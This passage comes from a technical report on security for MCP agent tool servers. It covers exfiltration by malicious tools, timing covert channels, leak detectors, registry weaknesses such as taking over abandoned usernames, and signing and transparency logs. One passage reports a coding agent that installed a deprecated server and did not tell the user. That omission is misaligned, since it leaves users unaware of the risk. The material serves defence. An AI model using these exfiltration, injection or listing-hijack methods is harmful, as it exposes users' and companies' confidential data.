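- *s(d)* is the saved information that the copy serving *d* may read.
- *t* is the clock time and random seed that the broker supplies.
- *r(d)* is the set of replies that this copy may receive.

When *d* is the OCR service, the inputs don't include the contents of the salary sheet, so changing every salary would not change the requests to the service.

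The proof starts from the fact that only the copy made for *d* can send anything to *d*. That copy starts from a process that has never held user data, and the broker gives it only the five inputs. A program's output depends only on its starting state and what it receives, so the copy's requests can depend only on that starting state and the five inputs. The proof does not depend on what the tool's code does, so it also covers disguised or dormant code.

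The theorem does depend on several assumptions about the system around the tool:

- The company has labelled its documents and set the clearances correctly.
- The copies are properly confined, and the germline process has never held user data.
- The Linux kernel, the broker and the signature check work as they should.
- The public information about a call contains no secrets.
- Anything a destination sends back counts as being as sensitive as the most sensitive data it may receive.

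Labelling documents correctly is likely to be the hardest part in practice. If someone labels the salary sheet "finance" by mistake, the system will let the OCR service receive it. The assumption about public information is also hard to meet, because it covers a tool's arguments. In the experiments, the arguments were only file paths and options, and the confidential text travelled separately as labelled documents. But many MCP tools take the text itself as an argument, as Gmail's "create_draft" does with the body of an email. A host would have to move such text into labelled documents first.

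The theorem does not cover leaks through timing. Hidden code could signal a secret by choosing when to send a request, even if the request itself is harmless. In one test, copies running at the same time could pass each other about 38 to 48 bits per second this way. Germline execution runs its copies one after another, which cut the rate to at most 0.61 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would still leak in about seven minutes of continuous signalling.

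The proof applies to the design, and nobody has proved that the prototype's code matches it. Aun and colleagues instead tested whether it does, for example by checking that the broker refuses a tool that opens a shared channel during setup.

### Leaks outside the theorem

Germline execution would probably not have stopped the Postmark theft. Postmark had to receive every email to deliver it, so a copy serving Postmark could legitimately hold the whole message. The malicious line added a recipient, and the theorem limits only the data in a request, not its instructions to the destination. A command to delete files could pass for the same reason. Aun and colleagues leave harmful commands to other controls, such as rules on a tool's arguments.

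Remote servers are another gap, because a user cannot copy a program that runs on someone else's machine. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP Registry (16%) offered a remote address but neither a downloadable package nor a link to source code. The system can only treat each reply from a remote tool as if it contained the most sensitive data the server may receive. In a small test, this stopped a remote tool from leaking data through the agent, but it also blocked all three public posts by a remote tool that was not leaking data. Labels based only on the current call blocked one of the three.

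The system can prevent a leak without anyone learning of the attempt, because it detects a suspicious request only by comparing two copies, and most calls need just one. When two copies did not match, Aun and colleagues could rerun the tool to check whether the forbidden document had caused the difference. This confirmed a violation for three of the four releases that produced mismatches. Anyone with the same release and documents can repeat the check, so it would be useful evidence against a publisher.

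### Ways to detect a leak

Detection needs less preparation than germline execution because it can monitor tools already in use, including remote ones. But it only helps if it recognises the leak, and Shen and colleagues point out that each step of a leak can look legitimate by itself. Reading a file and sending an email are both normal, so the leak is detectable only from the movement of data from the file to the email.

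Errico and colleagues recommend scanning content for personal data, passwords and confidential project names. If the software finds a match, it could remove the data, block the call or alert the security team. Scanners for secrets in code usually look for known patterns or random-looking strings, and *Argus* (2025) reports that they produce many false positives. They can also miss data that an attacker has encoded or split into small, harmless-looking pieces.

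A scanner can instead learn to recognize attacks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on recorded agent sessions, some of which contained attacks that changed a tool's input, its output, or both. Classifiers given only metadata, such as tool names and reply lengths, scored about 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best classifier that had access to the content scored 0.975.

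**Planted markers.** A *honeytoken* is fake data that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so finding it elsewhere strongly suggests a leak. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials as the classic types. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a version for agents, in which the model sees fake credentials while the real ones stay in a store that only the tool software reads. If a fake credential appears in the agent's output, a monitor reports a leak. This design doesn't cover credentials that leave in a tool call's arguments, which is an obvious route for an agent that uses MCP.

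Markers can also help test a tool before anyone relies on it. Aun and colleagues ran each of their 52 malicious releases through three calls with decoy data. The test missed many releases that waited for a trigger or a later call. The team also ran a static scan of the code after disguising the hidden routines.

**Traffic baselines.** Errico and colleagues suggest recording which tools each user normally uses, in what order, at what times and with how much data, so that software can flag unusual activity. They did not measure how well this works. General network monitoring may not be an adequate substitute. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) found that two standard tools raised almost no alerts on simulated MCP traffic, though the test runs were too short for one tool to recognise even simulated malware.

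Software can also follow data from where an agent read it to where the agent sent it. This is difficult because a language model may rewrite the data on the way. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, an auditing system that works from an agent's logs. In one of the paper's examples, a web page contains a hidden instruction to paraphrase a confidential patient note in a report. NeuroTaint compares the meaning of the two texts, so it can connect them even though they share no exact wording.

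A source can also influence an agent even if none of its text appears in the agent's output. For example, a poisoned search result can lead the agent to send its research to an outside address. NeuroTaint replaces the search result with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have sent the data. It also tracks data that an agent saves in one session and uses in a later one.

Tracing can start before an agent runs. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for risky sequences of tools. In a sample of 100 MCP servers, it found 19 such sequences that the researchers reproduced in a sandbox, including all six that a language model had found without the scanner.

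### Detection and false-alarm rates

The table gives the published rates. They come from different tests, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Test | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static scan (Aun and colleagues) | 52 malicious releases with disguised code | 1 of 52 | Not reported |
| Three calls with decoy data (Aun and colleagues) | 52 malicious releases | 28 of 52 | Not reported |
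| Classifier that reads content (Zavrak) | Sessions from the RAS-Eval collection | 92.7% of attacks | 7.1% of harmless sessions |
| The same classifier (Zavrak) | Sessions from the ATBench collection | 64.3% of attacks | 27.4% of harmless sessions |
| Tracing with NeuroTaint (Cai and colleagues) | 400 scenarios | 93.5% of the data flows it should find | 7.9% of the flows it reported |

Even the better of Zavrak's two results would mean too many false alarms in practice. If 10 of a company's 10,000 agent sessions contained an attack, the classifier would catch about nine of the attacks and raise about 700 false alarms. It would also have trouble with subtle attacks. A related model caught only 36.8% of the attacks that changed only a tool's input, for example by replacing one file path with another.

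The RAS-Eval result may also be too favourable. Its harmless sessions came from eight language models and its attacks from only one, so the classifier could have partly learned to recognise that model's style. Cai and colleagues built their own set of scenarios, and NeuroTaint needs a full log of the agent's activity, including the model's intermediate reasoning. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, adds that tracking where a tool's arguments came from can miss cases where the agent misreads a tool's output.

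Neither Zavrak's classifier nor NeuroTaint is well suited to catching the OCR tool, because both examine what passes between the agent and its tools. The agent asked for the text of an invoice and received it. The server sent the salary sheet to the OCR service in a separate request, which would not appear in that exchange. A scanner on the server's outgoing traffic could catch the leak, but only if it could decrypt the request and recognise the data.

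Zavrak's classifier judges a session only after it has ended, and NeuroTaint works from completed logs, so both would report a leak after the data had gone. A late report can still help a company replace stolen passwords or remove a malicious tool, but it cannot undo the leak of a salary sheet.

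## The official MCP Registry and what it checks

The controls described so far take effect after a user has chosen a server. A registry could help earlier, while the user is deciding what to install. The MCP project opened its official registry in September 2025. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the whole registry, counted 21,643 servers and 72,606 server versions in August 2026.

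The registry stores information about servers but not their code. Each entry gives a server's name, description and location, which may be a package on a host such as npm or the web address of a remote server. Some other catalogues are larger. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a survey of 17 marketplaces, reports 45,340 servers in MCP World, a catalogue run by the Chinese company Baidu.

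The official registry is still in preview. In late November 2026, Model Context Protocol still warned in its login instructions of breaking changes and possible data resets before general availability. Its April charter for the registry's working group lists the finished version of the registry's interface but gives no target date.

### One server from package to listing

Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart* takes a small weather server through publication. Suppose its developer has the GitHub username "alice":

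1. Alice adds a line to the package's settings file with the name the server will have in the registry, "io.github.alice/weather".
2. She uploads the package to npm.
3. She writes server.json, a short file that contains the server's name, description and version, a link to its source code, and the npm package to install.
4. She logs in to the registry by entering a code on GitHub's website. The registry then lets her publish under names that begin with "io.github.alice/".
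5. She submits server.json. The registry looks up the npm package and compares the name inside it with the name in server.json. If they match, it adds the entry, and other software can find the server by searching.

A company can use its own domain instead of a GitHub account. It creates a cryptographic key pair, puts the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and logs in with the private key. It can then publish under a name such as "com.example/weather".

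| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| server.json | How the publisher describes the server | Whether the description and source link are accurate |
| GitHub login | The publisher controls the account | Who the publisher is, and whether they are honest |
| Domain login | The publisher controls the domain | Whether the domain belongs to the company a user has in mind |
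| Package check | The package names the same server | What the code does, and whether it matches the linked source |
| Listing | The entry passed these checks when it was published | Whether anyone has reviewed the server |

The name check is useful against impersonation because it would have stopped the developer of the fake Postmark server from listing it under Postmark's domain. But the developer could still have listed it under a personal GitHub username, with "postmark-mcp" after the slash, and users would have had to know which name to expect before the slash. *The State of MCP Registries*, published by SafeDep, a company that sells software-security tools, describes the same problem with look-alike names.

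The maintainers have tightened one of these rules so that only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name. Previously, any member could do so and could therefore overwrite the organisation's entries.

### Matching the package to its publisher

The package check works because only someone who can publish a package can put a server's name inside it, so a stranger can't list a well-known package as their own. They can still copy its code into a new package and add their own server's name. The Postmark theft began with a copied package.

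According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, where the registry checks for a server's name depends on the package type. For npm packages, the name goes in the settings file. For packages on PyPI or on NuGet, which hosts packages for Microsoft's .NET software, the name goes in the README, where the developer may hide it in a comment. For Docker images, the name goes in a label.

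The check is weakest for MCPB packages, which are bundles that developers attach to releases on GitHub or GitLab. The address must contain the string "mcp", but this doesn't connect the file with its publisher. The entry must also include a hash, a fingerprint of the file that changes if the file does. The registry doesn't verify the hash, but MCP clients do before installation, so they should refuse the file if somebody later swaps it.

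The registry's own software has had security flaws too. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) describes one that affected Docker images, for which the only proof of ownership the registry requires is a label on the image. When the image host refused a lookup because it had received too many requests, the registry skipped the label check and accepted the entry.

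### What stays fixed after publication

A version's metadata can't change after the publisher submits it. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning Published MCP Servers* requires a new version number for every update and bans ranges such as "1.2 or later". An entry for an npm package therefore points to one version, and a host that follows it won't silently pick up the next release.

This rule does much less for remote servers, since the entry fixes only a web address and the operator can replace the program behind it. In the August census, 35.9% of version records included a remote address. Docker images fall in between, because a publisher may identify an image by its digest, which is tied to the exact contents, or by a tag such as "1.0.0", which the publisher can usually move to a different image.

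None of the 72,606 version records contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. An entry doesn't show users which tools a server will offer or the descriptions that the model will see. A poisoned description could therefore appear after publication without any change to the entry.

### Moderation

The official MCP Registry is "quite permissive", according to Model Context Protocol's moderation policy. Maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They leave up servers that are buggy, duplicate others or have security vulnerabilities. Users of the registry's data "should assume minimal-to-no moderation".

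The registry can reasonably keep vulnerable servers listed. A flaw doesn't make a server malicious, and if flaws are as common as research cited by Docker suggests, a ban would remove a large part of the registry. Marking vulnerable servers would be more useful than banning them, but the maintainers leave that to other catalogues.

Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that anyone who finds a malicious server should report it to the package host and then open an issue on the registry's GitHub page. If the maintainers agree, they change the entry's status to "deleted", though the entry normally remains readable. Catalogues that copy the registry then have to update their own entries. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests that they fetch new data about once an hour and recommends that they keep each server's status current. Removal does not affect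 copies that people have already installed. In the Postmark case, those copies went on leaking email.

### Why the maintainers keep it light

The maintainers never meant the registry to judge servers. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Design Principles* rules out features that need constant human attention. It also rules out ranking and quality judgments, leaving them to the software and catalogues that use the registry's data. This is partly to keep the registry neutral, since competing companies support the project.

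The working group is also too small to review the versions that publishers add. Its charter lists four current members and a weekly half-hour meeting, while publishers added roughly 200 versions a day in the registry's first year.

The launch post from Model Context Protocol (2025) gives a more positive reason. Developers describe their server once, and many other catalogues can build on that record for users with different needs. A marketplace might add ratings, while a bank might keep its own short list. Model Context Protocol's overview page for the registry says that host applications should get their data from these downstream catalogues, not directly from the official registry. The page assigns security scanning to the downstream catalogues and to package hosts such as npm.

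Critics reply that users will mistake a listing for approval. OX Security, which sells security software, argues in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that developers trust too much of what they see in code repositories and are repeating the mistake with MCP. OX thinks even a review of the public code would not be enough, because a remote server can run different code. SafeDep thinks the registry has solved the problem of finding servers but not of knowing which to trust, and wants a vetted catalogue built on top of it.

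Neither company measured what users believe about a listing, so the objection is plausible but unproven. The project's wording gives the objection some support. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), the registry compares itself to an app store, and people generally expect an app store to have checked its apps. The charter also refers to letting users install servers "with confidence". Yet Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) disclaims any guarantee of safety and urges users to evaluate each server themselves.

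The division of labour is reasonable in principle, but it depends on somebody downstream checking the servers. The earlier thefts give little reason to expect that. npm distributed the fake Postmark server until its developer deleted it, and the trading servers never went through a package host. In a test by OX Security, 9 of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

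### Curated and private catalogues

Augment Code, a company that makes AI coding tools, says GitHub chooses servers for its catalogue using "repository signals", meaning information about a server's code repository, whereas the official registry relies on verified names. If those signals include stars and recent activity, attackers could fake them, as the trading-server attackers did. One blocked server shows that GitHub does check something, but we can't tell from one case how often a better disguised server would get in.

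Docker describes its catalogue as a curated collection of verified servers and distributes them as container images. Users who install from it therefore get some isolation as well as Docker's judgment about which servers to include, but they can't tell from the word "verified" what Docker checked.

| Catalogue | Who decides what goes in | Basis for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | The publisher | Control of the name, and a matching name in the package |
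| GitHub MCP Registry | GitHub | Signals from the code repository |
| Docker MCP Catalog | Docker | Docker's own verification |
| A private registry | The company's administrators | Whatever the company requires |

A private registry can be the strictest of these. The official project publishes its interface for others to copy but doesn't support companies that want to run its code. *Model Context Protocol Registry* explains that an organisation can point GitHub Copilot at a registry and restrict developers to the servers listed there, which makes the registry an allowlist. The company can then review every update before listing it, as Errico and colleagues recommend. But someone has to do these reviews, and the restriction applies only in hosts that enforce it.

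### Dead links and names that others can claim

Researchers have surveyed listed MCP servers several times, mostly using catalogues other than the official registry. For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six catalogues in June and July 2025, before the official registry opened. Four of the catalogues only link to code stored elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub.

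In those four, Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links. For 212 of them, the GitHub account no longer existed. GitHub releases a deleted username after 90 days, so an attacker could register it, recreate the missing repository and take over the listing. Another 304 servers were open to a related attack because their owners had changed usernames. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, but only until someone else claims the old name and recreates the repository there.

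Li and Gao looked up accounts but did not try to take any over. Some of the 212 names may still have been in the waiting period, so an attacker might have been able to claim fewer than 212 that day.

They also found that nine of the 5,659 sample settings developers had posted for their servers on mcp.so contained the developer's own GitHub token. Five of the tokens still worked in July 2025, and anyone who copied one might have been able to change the server's code. Li and Gao's scanner also identified 833 servers with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions.

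The official registry's name check might not prevent the username attack. It establishes who controls an account at login, so someone who took over an abandoned username would presumably pass and could publish under the old name. The same goes for someone who takes over an expired domain.

In a survey published in autumn 2026, OX Security reduced a list of 15,465 servers to 5,095 distinct hostnames, the addresses of the machines that agents contact. About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer worked. Six belonged to expired domains that anyone could buy for $4 to $12 a year, and a buyer would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server.

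OX gives more prominence to location, reporting that 15.6% of hostnames led to machines outside the United States. That matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, but it is little evidence about security, and only 37 of the hostnames led to machines in China or Russia. The survey's scope is also slightly unclear, because OX's article mentions five registries, while *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) names three: the official one, GitHub's and one run by the coding tool Cline.

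### Flaws in the code, and scanners that disagree

*Agent Smith in Action*, the academic study behind the scanner for risky tool sequences, tested 100 servers by hand and examined the code of 10,121. The researchers collected 17,972 records from GitHub and four marketplaces between April and July 2025. They discarded more than two in five of these because they were dead links, duplicates, projects that did not start an MCP server, or servers with no tools.

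The scanner reported 27,123 possible flaws in those servers, nearly a third of which took a sequence of tools to exploit. In one example, a tool for running commands blocks dangerous commands, but a second tool on the same server can write them to a file that the first tool will then run. A reviewer who checked each tool separately could easily approve both.

Those are reports, not confirmed flaws. The researchers tried to reproduce all 150 reports from their 100-server sample and succeeded with 124. They put other scanners through the same test:

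| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own, SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 |
| A language model given the code | 126 | 64 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 |
| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 2 | 0 |

The researchers were judging their own product, and Cisco's scanner checks mainly for tools that don't match their descriptions. Still, a catalogue that relied on one of the established tools would have relayed mostly false warnings. It would also have missed real flaws. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP did not.

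Other work supports this doubt about scanners. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, discusses a July 2026 study of 64,611 servers in which existing scanners flagged 96.89% as risky, and which concluded that these signals were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. When results differ this much, a score depends more on the scanner's rules than on the server.

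The security company Trend Micro had a similar experience in *Hunt Them All*, a sweep of 19,000 servers. An AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. An agent built on a different model then checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and classified only 438 as real, and people still had to review those.

Studies of source code are also limited because, as *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out, a running server can differ from its repository. The operator may use another version or change the settings, so a flaw in the code may be unreachable in practice, and a server with sound code may be badly configured.

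### Agents that install abandoned servers

All of these checks help only if somebody consults a catalogue, and a coding agent may not. When a developer asks it to "set up a GitHub MCP", the agent may choose a package name from its training data.

The security company Glow Labs studied transcripts of coding sessions in which agents installed unmaintained MCP servers (Zorz, 2026, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*). In one case, the agent skipped the server that GitHub maintains and installed an old Anthropic example server whose repository was archived and would get no more security updates. Glow Labs saw this problem with several hosts, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

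In 98% of the sessions, the old name appeared to come from the model's memory. In the rest, the user had asked for the old package. Glow Labs looked only at sessions where an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake. The packages still seem to be widely used. They have been downloaded from npm more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, and five are among npm's 100 most popular for MCP. Automated systems can download a package repeatedly, so the number of affected people is probably far smaller.

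Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An injected instruction can use this flaw to start any program on the computer, even though the user has approved only web browsing. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix the flaw. Nobody has yet seen an attack that uses it.

The official registry can mark a server as "deprecated", but an agent that installs from npm without checking the registry won't see the label. In one session, the agent did check npm and saw a notice that the package was deprecated, but installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at the company, suggests that hosts refuse abandoned servers, or at least warn the user, and check installed servers as well as new ones. This would work only if every host did it. Retraining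 the models would also help, but Cohen considers that too expensive to be likely, and it would have to be repeated each time a popular server was abandoned.

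## Signatures, build records and public logs for MCP servers

The official registry checks who controls a server's name, but not whether the package contains the code in the linked repository. In the Postmark theft, the npm package contained malicious code that was not in the GitHub repository. Errico and colleagues therefore want registries to let users verify a server before running it, using methods that already protect website certificates and other software.

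Errico and colleagues propose combining signatures, reproducible builds and public logs. Gateways or MCP software would check signatures before starting a server. The registry would also publish evidence of what each server does in practice, such as which tools it offers and which outside services it contacts. Reputation would depend on security reviews, audits and incident reports as well as popularity. They leave open how to make these measures easy enough for developers to use, and they don't mention revocation, the means of withdrawing trust, which a registry also needs.

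| User's question | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who published this package? | A signature | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Does it come from the published source? | A build record or reproducible build | Whether the source is safe |
| Did everyone see the same release, and what has changed? | A transparency log | Whether anyone is watching the log |
| Is it still trusted? | A revocation list | Whether the host checks the list |

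### Signatures

Signing software computes a package's hash and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one byte of the package has changed. This protects a package on its way from the developer to the user. It doesn't help if someone steals the private key, because the thief can then sign anything.

Sigstore, a set of free signing tools for open-source software, removes the need to guard a key for years. Developers log in with an existing identity, such as a GitHub account, and receive a certificate that is valid only briefly. Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, describe a system for container images that uses some of Sigstore's components. They did not design it for MCP, but many MCP servers come as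 container images. It signs an image like this:

1. The developer's build system sends the image's hash to a signing service, along with a token that identifies the developer.
2. The service creates a new pair of keys and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the developer.
3. The service signs the hash and destroys the private key.
4. It submits the signature and certificate to a public log, which returns a proof that it has recorded them.
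5. The signature, certificate and proof go into a file stored next to the image.

An attacker who later breaks into the build system won't find a signing key, but may find the token and could use it to have a malicious image signed. Fotiou and colleagues acknowledge that such an image would pass every check at first. A release in which the publisher had hidden malicious code, as in Aun and colleagues' experiment, would too.

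### Build records and reproducible builds

A build record, or provenance attestation, is a signed statement of which source code a package came from and which automated process built it. The build service produces it, so a developer can't simply claim that a package matches a public repository. npm includes one by default with every package published through Trusted Publishing, which became generally available in July 2025. GitHub, which owns npm, promised in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) that users could "verify where and how your package was built".

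The developer of the fake Postmark server could have obtained a valid build record too, but it would have named the developer's own repository. A user who expected ActiveCampaign's repository could have noticed the difference. Someone reviewing the named repository would also have seen the line that copied the emails, because the package would have been built from that code.

A build record is only as reliable as the service that built the package. If an attacker compromises that service, the service can add malicious code and still issue a record that names the right source. Developers can reduce this risk by making the build reproducible, so that anyone who repeats it from the same source gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Independent parties can then build the package and compare hashes. A mismatch means that something other than the published source went into one of the files.

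To make a build reproducible, the developer has to pin the version of every component and build tool and remove anything that changes between builds, such as timestamps. Someone also has to rebuild each server, which is unlikely to happen for thousands of small MCP servers unless a registry does it automatically.

### How a public log works

A signature and a build record describe one release. They don't show whether the publisher made another release for selected victims, or whether someone else has been signing releases in the publisher's name. A transparency log makes both visible if users accept only logged releases.

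Most such logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash called the root. Suppose a log has eight entries, with hashes *h1* to *h8*. The log hashes them in pairs, so that *h12 = H(h1, h2)*, where *H* is the hash function. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until only the root is left. If anyone changes an entry, the root changes too.

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends the user three hashes: *h4*, *h12* and *h5678*. The user already has the entry and can compute *h3* from it. The user then works up the tree:

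- *h34 = H(h3, h4)*
- *h1234 = H(h12, h34)*
- *root = H(h1234, h5678)*

If the result matches the log's published root, the entry is in the log. To fake a proof, an attacker would have to find different data with the same hash, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log with 16,384 entries needs 14 hashes, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384. The official MCP Registry's 72,606 version records would need at most 17, or 544 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. That is small enough for a host to check a proof every time it installs a server.

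This proof of inclusion applies only to the root the user has seen. A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one of them to a chosen victim. To prevent this, users and independent monitors compare roots. They can also ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier version of the log.

Errico and colleagues propose logs that record a server's releases and also show when it adds or removes a tool or changes its permissions. The public could then see if the server's access suddenly expanded.

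### Watching the log

Monitors check for new entries and alert the people concerned. A company might learn, for example, that someone had signed a release in its name when none of its developers was working. In Fotiou and colleagues' analysis, detection takes no longer than the interval between a monitor's checks. This assumes the monitor recognises the entry as unauthorised, which is much easier for the company being impersonated than for a stranger.

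Monitoring would have helped less against the fake Postmark server. Its developer published it under a personal account, so ActiveCampaign would have seen nothing unusual in its own releases. To catch it, a monitor would have had to look for similar names or examine the code.

Fotiou and colleagues also suggest that users accept a release only after it has been in the log for a set time. Koi reported the malicious Postmark version eight days after the release date given by The Hacker News, so a one-week wait would have been too short to protect users, but two weeks would have been enough. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a company might apply the wait to ordinary updates and let urgent fixes through after a review.

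### Revocation

Short-lived keys leave less for a thief to steal, but they don't make a bad release expire. In Fotiou and colleagues' design, the user's system checks that the log recorded the signature while the certificate was valid, so people can install an old release long after its certificate has expired. A malicious release will also keep passing this check unless someone blocks it specifically.

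When a company discovers a malicious image, the recommended response is to withdraw the compromised developer's permission to sign, put the image's hash on a deny-list, and remove or roll back any running copies. Nobody can delete the image's log entry, but the company can add a notice that the release is malicious.

A deny-list works only if the host checks it, and checking once at installation isn't enough. A host that checked OSV's database before every start could have refused to run installed copies of the fake Postmark server once OSV had listed it. A copy that was already running would have continued until it was restarted.

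The host also needs a rule for when it can't reach the list. If it refuses to start any server, a network failure can stop everyone's work. If it starts the server anyway, an attacker who can block the connection can keep a revoked server running.

### ToolHive's checks

ToolHive, a program from Stacklok, runs MCP servers in containers and already performs some of these checks. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* (June 2025, last modified January 2026) describes the checks made when a user starts a server from ToolHive's own registry. ToolHive computes the image's hash, looks for signatures and build records, and checks them against certificate authorities it trusts. It then compares the build details with those in the registry.

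For GitHub's MCP server, the registry entry lists:

- the source repository, "github/github-mcp-server"
- the workflow file that should have built and signed the image (a workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically)
- the type of machine that ran the build, which must be one of GitHub's own
- the organisation that should have issued the signing certificate

An image built on a laptop or from a copied repository would fail the comparison. This is better than accepting any valid signature because users don't have to know whose signature to expect, though they must trust Stacklok to have listed the right repository.

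Users can set ToolHive to skip the checks, warn when an image fails them, or refuse to run that image. Stacklok says that warning, the default, suits a period when many developers don't yet sign their servers, and that refusing is better for production. Given how people respond to permission prompts, a warning probably won't stop many of them from running an unverified server.

### Signing each tool request

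A different kind of signature protects the agent's calls to its tools. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, use the word "manifest" for a record of a single tool request, unlike AgentBound's manifests, which list a server's permissions. They define it as:

*M = (Mu, Mm, τ)*

*Mu* is the part of the request the user can see, such as the type of task. *Mm* contains the details needed to run the task, including the tool, its inputs and its permitted access. The timestamp *τ* limits how long the request stays valid (300 seconds in the paper's example).

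Suppose a user asks an agent to check a transaction log for fraud:

1. The model proposes a call to a risk-analysis tool, and the software turns the proposal into a manifest.
2. The software checks that the policy allows this tool and this access, and that the timestamp is recent. If any check fails, the request stops here.
3. It puts the fields into a standard format, so that the same request always has the same hash, and signs the hash with a key that the model can't access.
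4. A verifier checks the signature before the tool runs.
5. The system adds the request to a log built as a Merkle tree, for later audits.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested the system with three language models, in four scenarios and with up to 50,000 requests at a time:

| Scenario | Tampering | Rejected | Average verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Reusing an expired request for clinical records | 99.2% | 3.8 ms |
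| Finance | Requesting more access than the policy allows | 98.7% | 4.1 ms |
| Document search | Changing the tool or hidden details of the request | 99.4% | 4.5 ms |
| Several agents working together | Altering hidden details and making fields inconsistent | 98.9% | 4.8 ms |

The delay is small enough to ignore for most tool calls. High rejection rates are to be expected, because fixed rules and sound signatures should catch almost all such tampering. The paper puts the chance of a successful forgery near zero, yet about 1% of invalid requests still got through, which suggests a problem in the software or the test rather than in the cryptography.

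The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without signatures, the share of invalid requests it accepted rose from 0.8% to 18.7%. Without the timestamp check, it detected only 22.8% of reused requests, down from 99.1%. Without the log, the completeness of the audit record fell from 99.5% to 42.3%. So the parts do different jobs, and a signature alone would not stop an attacker from resending an old request.

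Revocation caused the most problems. Only about 80% of verifications succeeded, regardless of the number of requests. In the largest test, one of the two signing keys accounted for more than 7,400 revocation-related failures. According to the paper, many failures came from delays between revoking a key and updating the verifiers. The other key signed more than 80% of the requests in that test, so revoking it would have disrupted most of the work.

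These results are weak evidence about real use. The requests were synthetic, and the paper's description of the setup is unfinished. It lists options for the hash function and signature method, with a reminder to "specify" the one used. It also omits the number of runs.

This system checks that a request is authentic and within policy, but even a perfect version would not verify the MCP server, whose code can do something else after receiving the request. In the Postmark case, the system would have signed a request to send an email to the right person, and the log would have shown nothing wrong. Jamshidi and colleagues exclude compromised suppliers from their study.

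### MCPS and who holds the keys

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing both messages and tool definitions. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. This version was an individual submission from March 2026, due to expire in September.

Under MCPS, each client and server has a "passport" that ties its public key to an identity and a web address. A trust authority, like those that issue website certificates, signs the passport. The server's author signs each tool's name, description and list of inputs together, so nobody else can alter a description without making the signature invalid.

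The draft defines five levels of trust. Level 0 is MCP as it works today, and a passport signed only by its owner stays at level 0. Level 1 accepts any trust authority, while level 2 accepts only those the user's software already trusts. Level 3 also requires signed tool definitions and proof that the passport's owner controls the web address. At level 4, the authority must have audited the agent's security, and the software must check for revocation in real time.

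| System | What it signs | Who holds the signing key | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHive with Sigstore | A server's container image | Nobody for long, as Sigstore's certificates are short-lived | The server's developer and the user |
| Fotiou and colleagues' design | A container image | A signing service, which destroys the key after one use | The developer's build system and whoever runs the image |
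| Jamshidi and colleagues' system | A single tool request | A protected component in the agent's own system | Whoever runs the agent |
| MCPS | Messages and tool definitions | Each client and server | Clients, servers and at least one trust authority |

Jamshidi and colleagues' system is the easiest for one company to adopt because it doesn't depend on the people who write the servers, but for the same reason it can't establish much about them. ToolHive depends on server developers signing their images, though GitHub's build system can do most of the signing work.

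MCPS depends the most on other parties. Software that doesn't support it ignores the signatures, so a client can adopt it and still work with older servers, but the signatures don't protect those connections. Any organisation can run its own trust authority, which avoids a single central gatekeeper but leaves users or their companies to decide which authorities to trust. The clearance assertions in Enclawed's system raise the same question of whom to trust.

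Sharif acknowledges that the operator of a malicious server can validly sign a poisoned description. Only the level 4 audit requires anyone to look beyond the signature, and the audit's quality depends on the authority.

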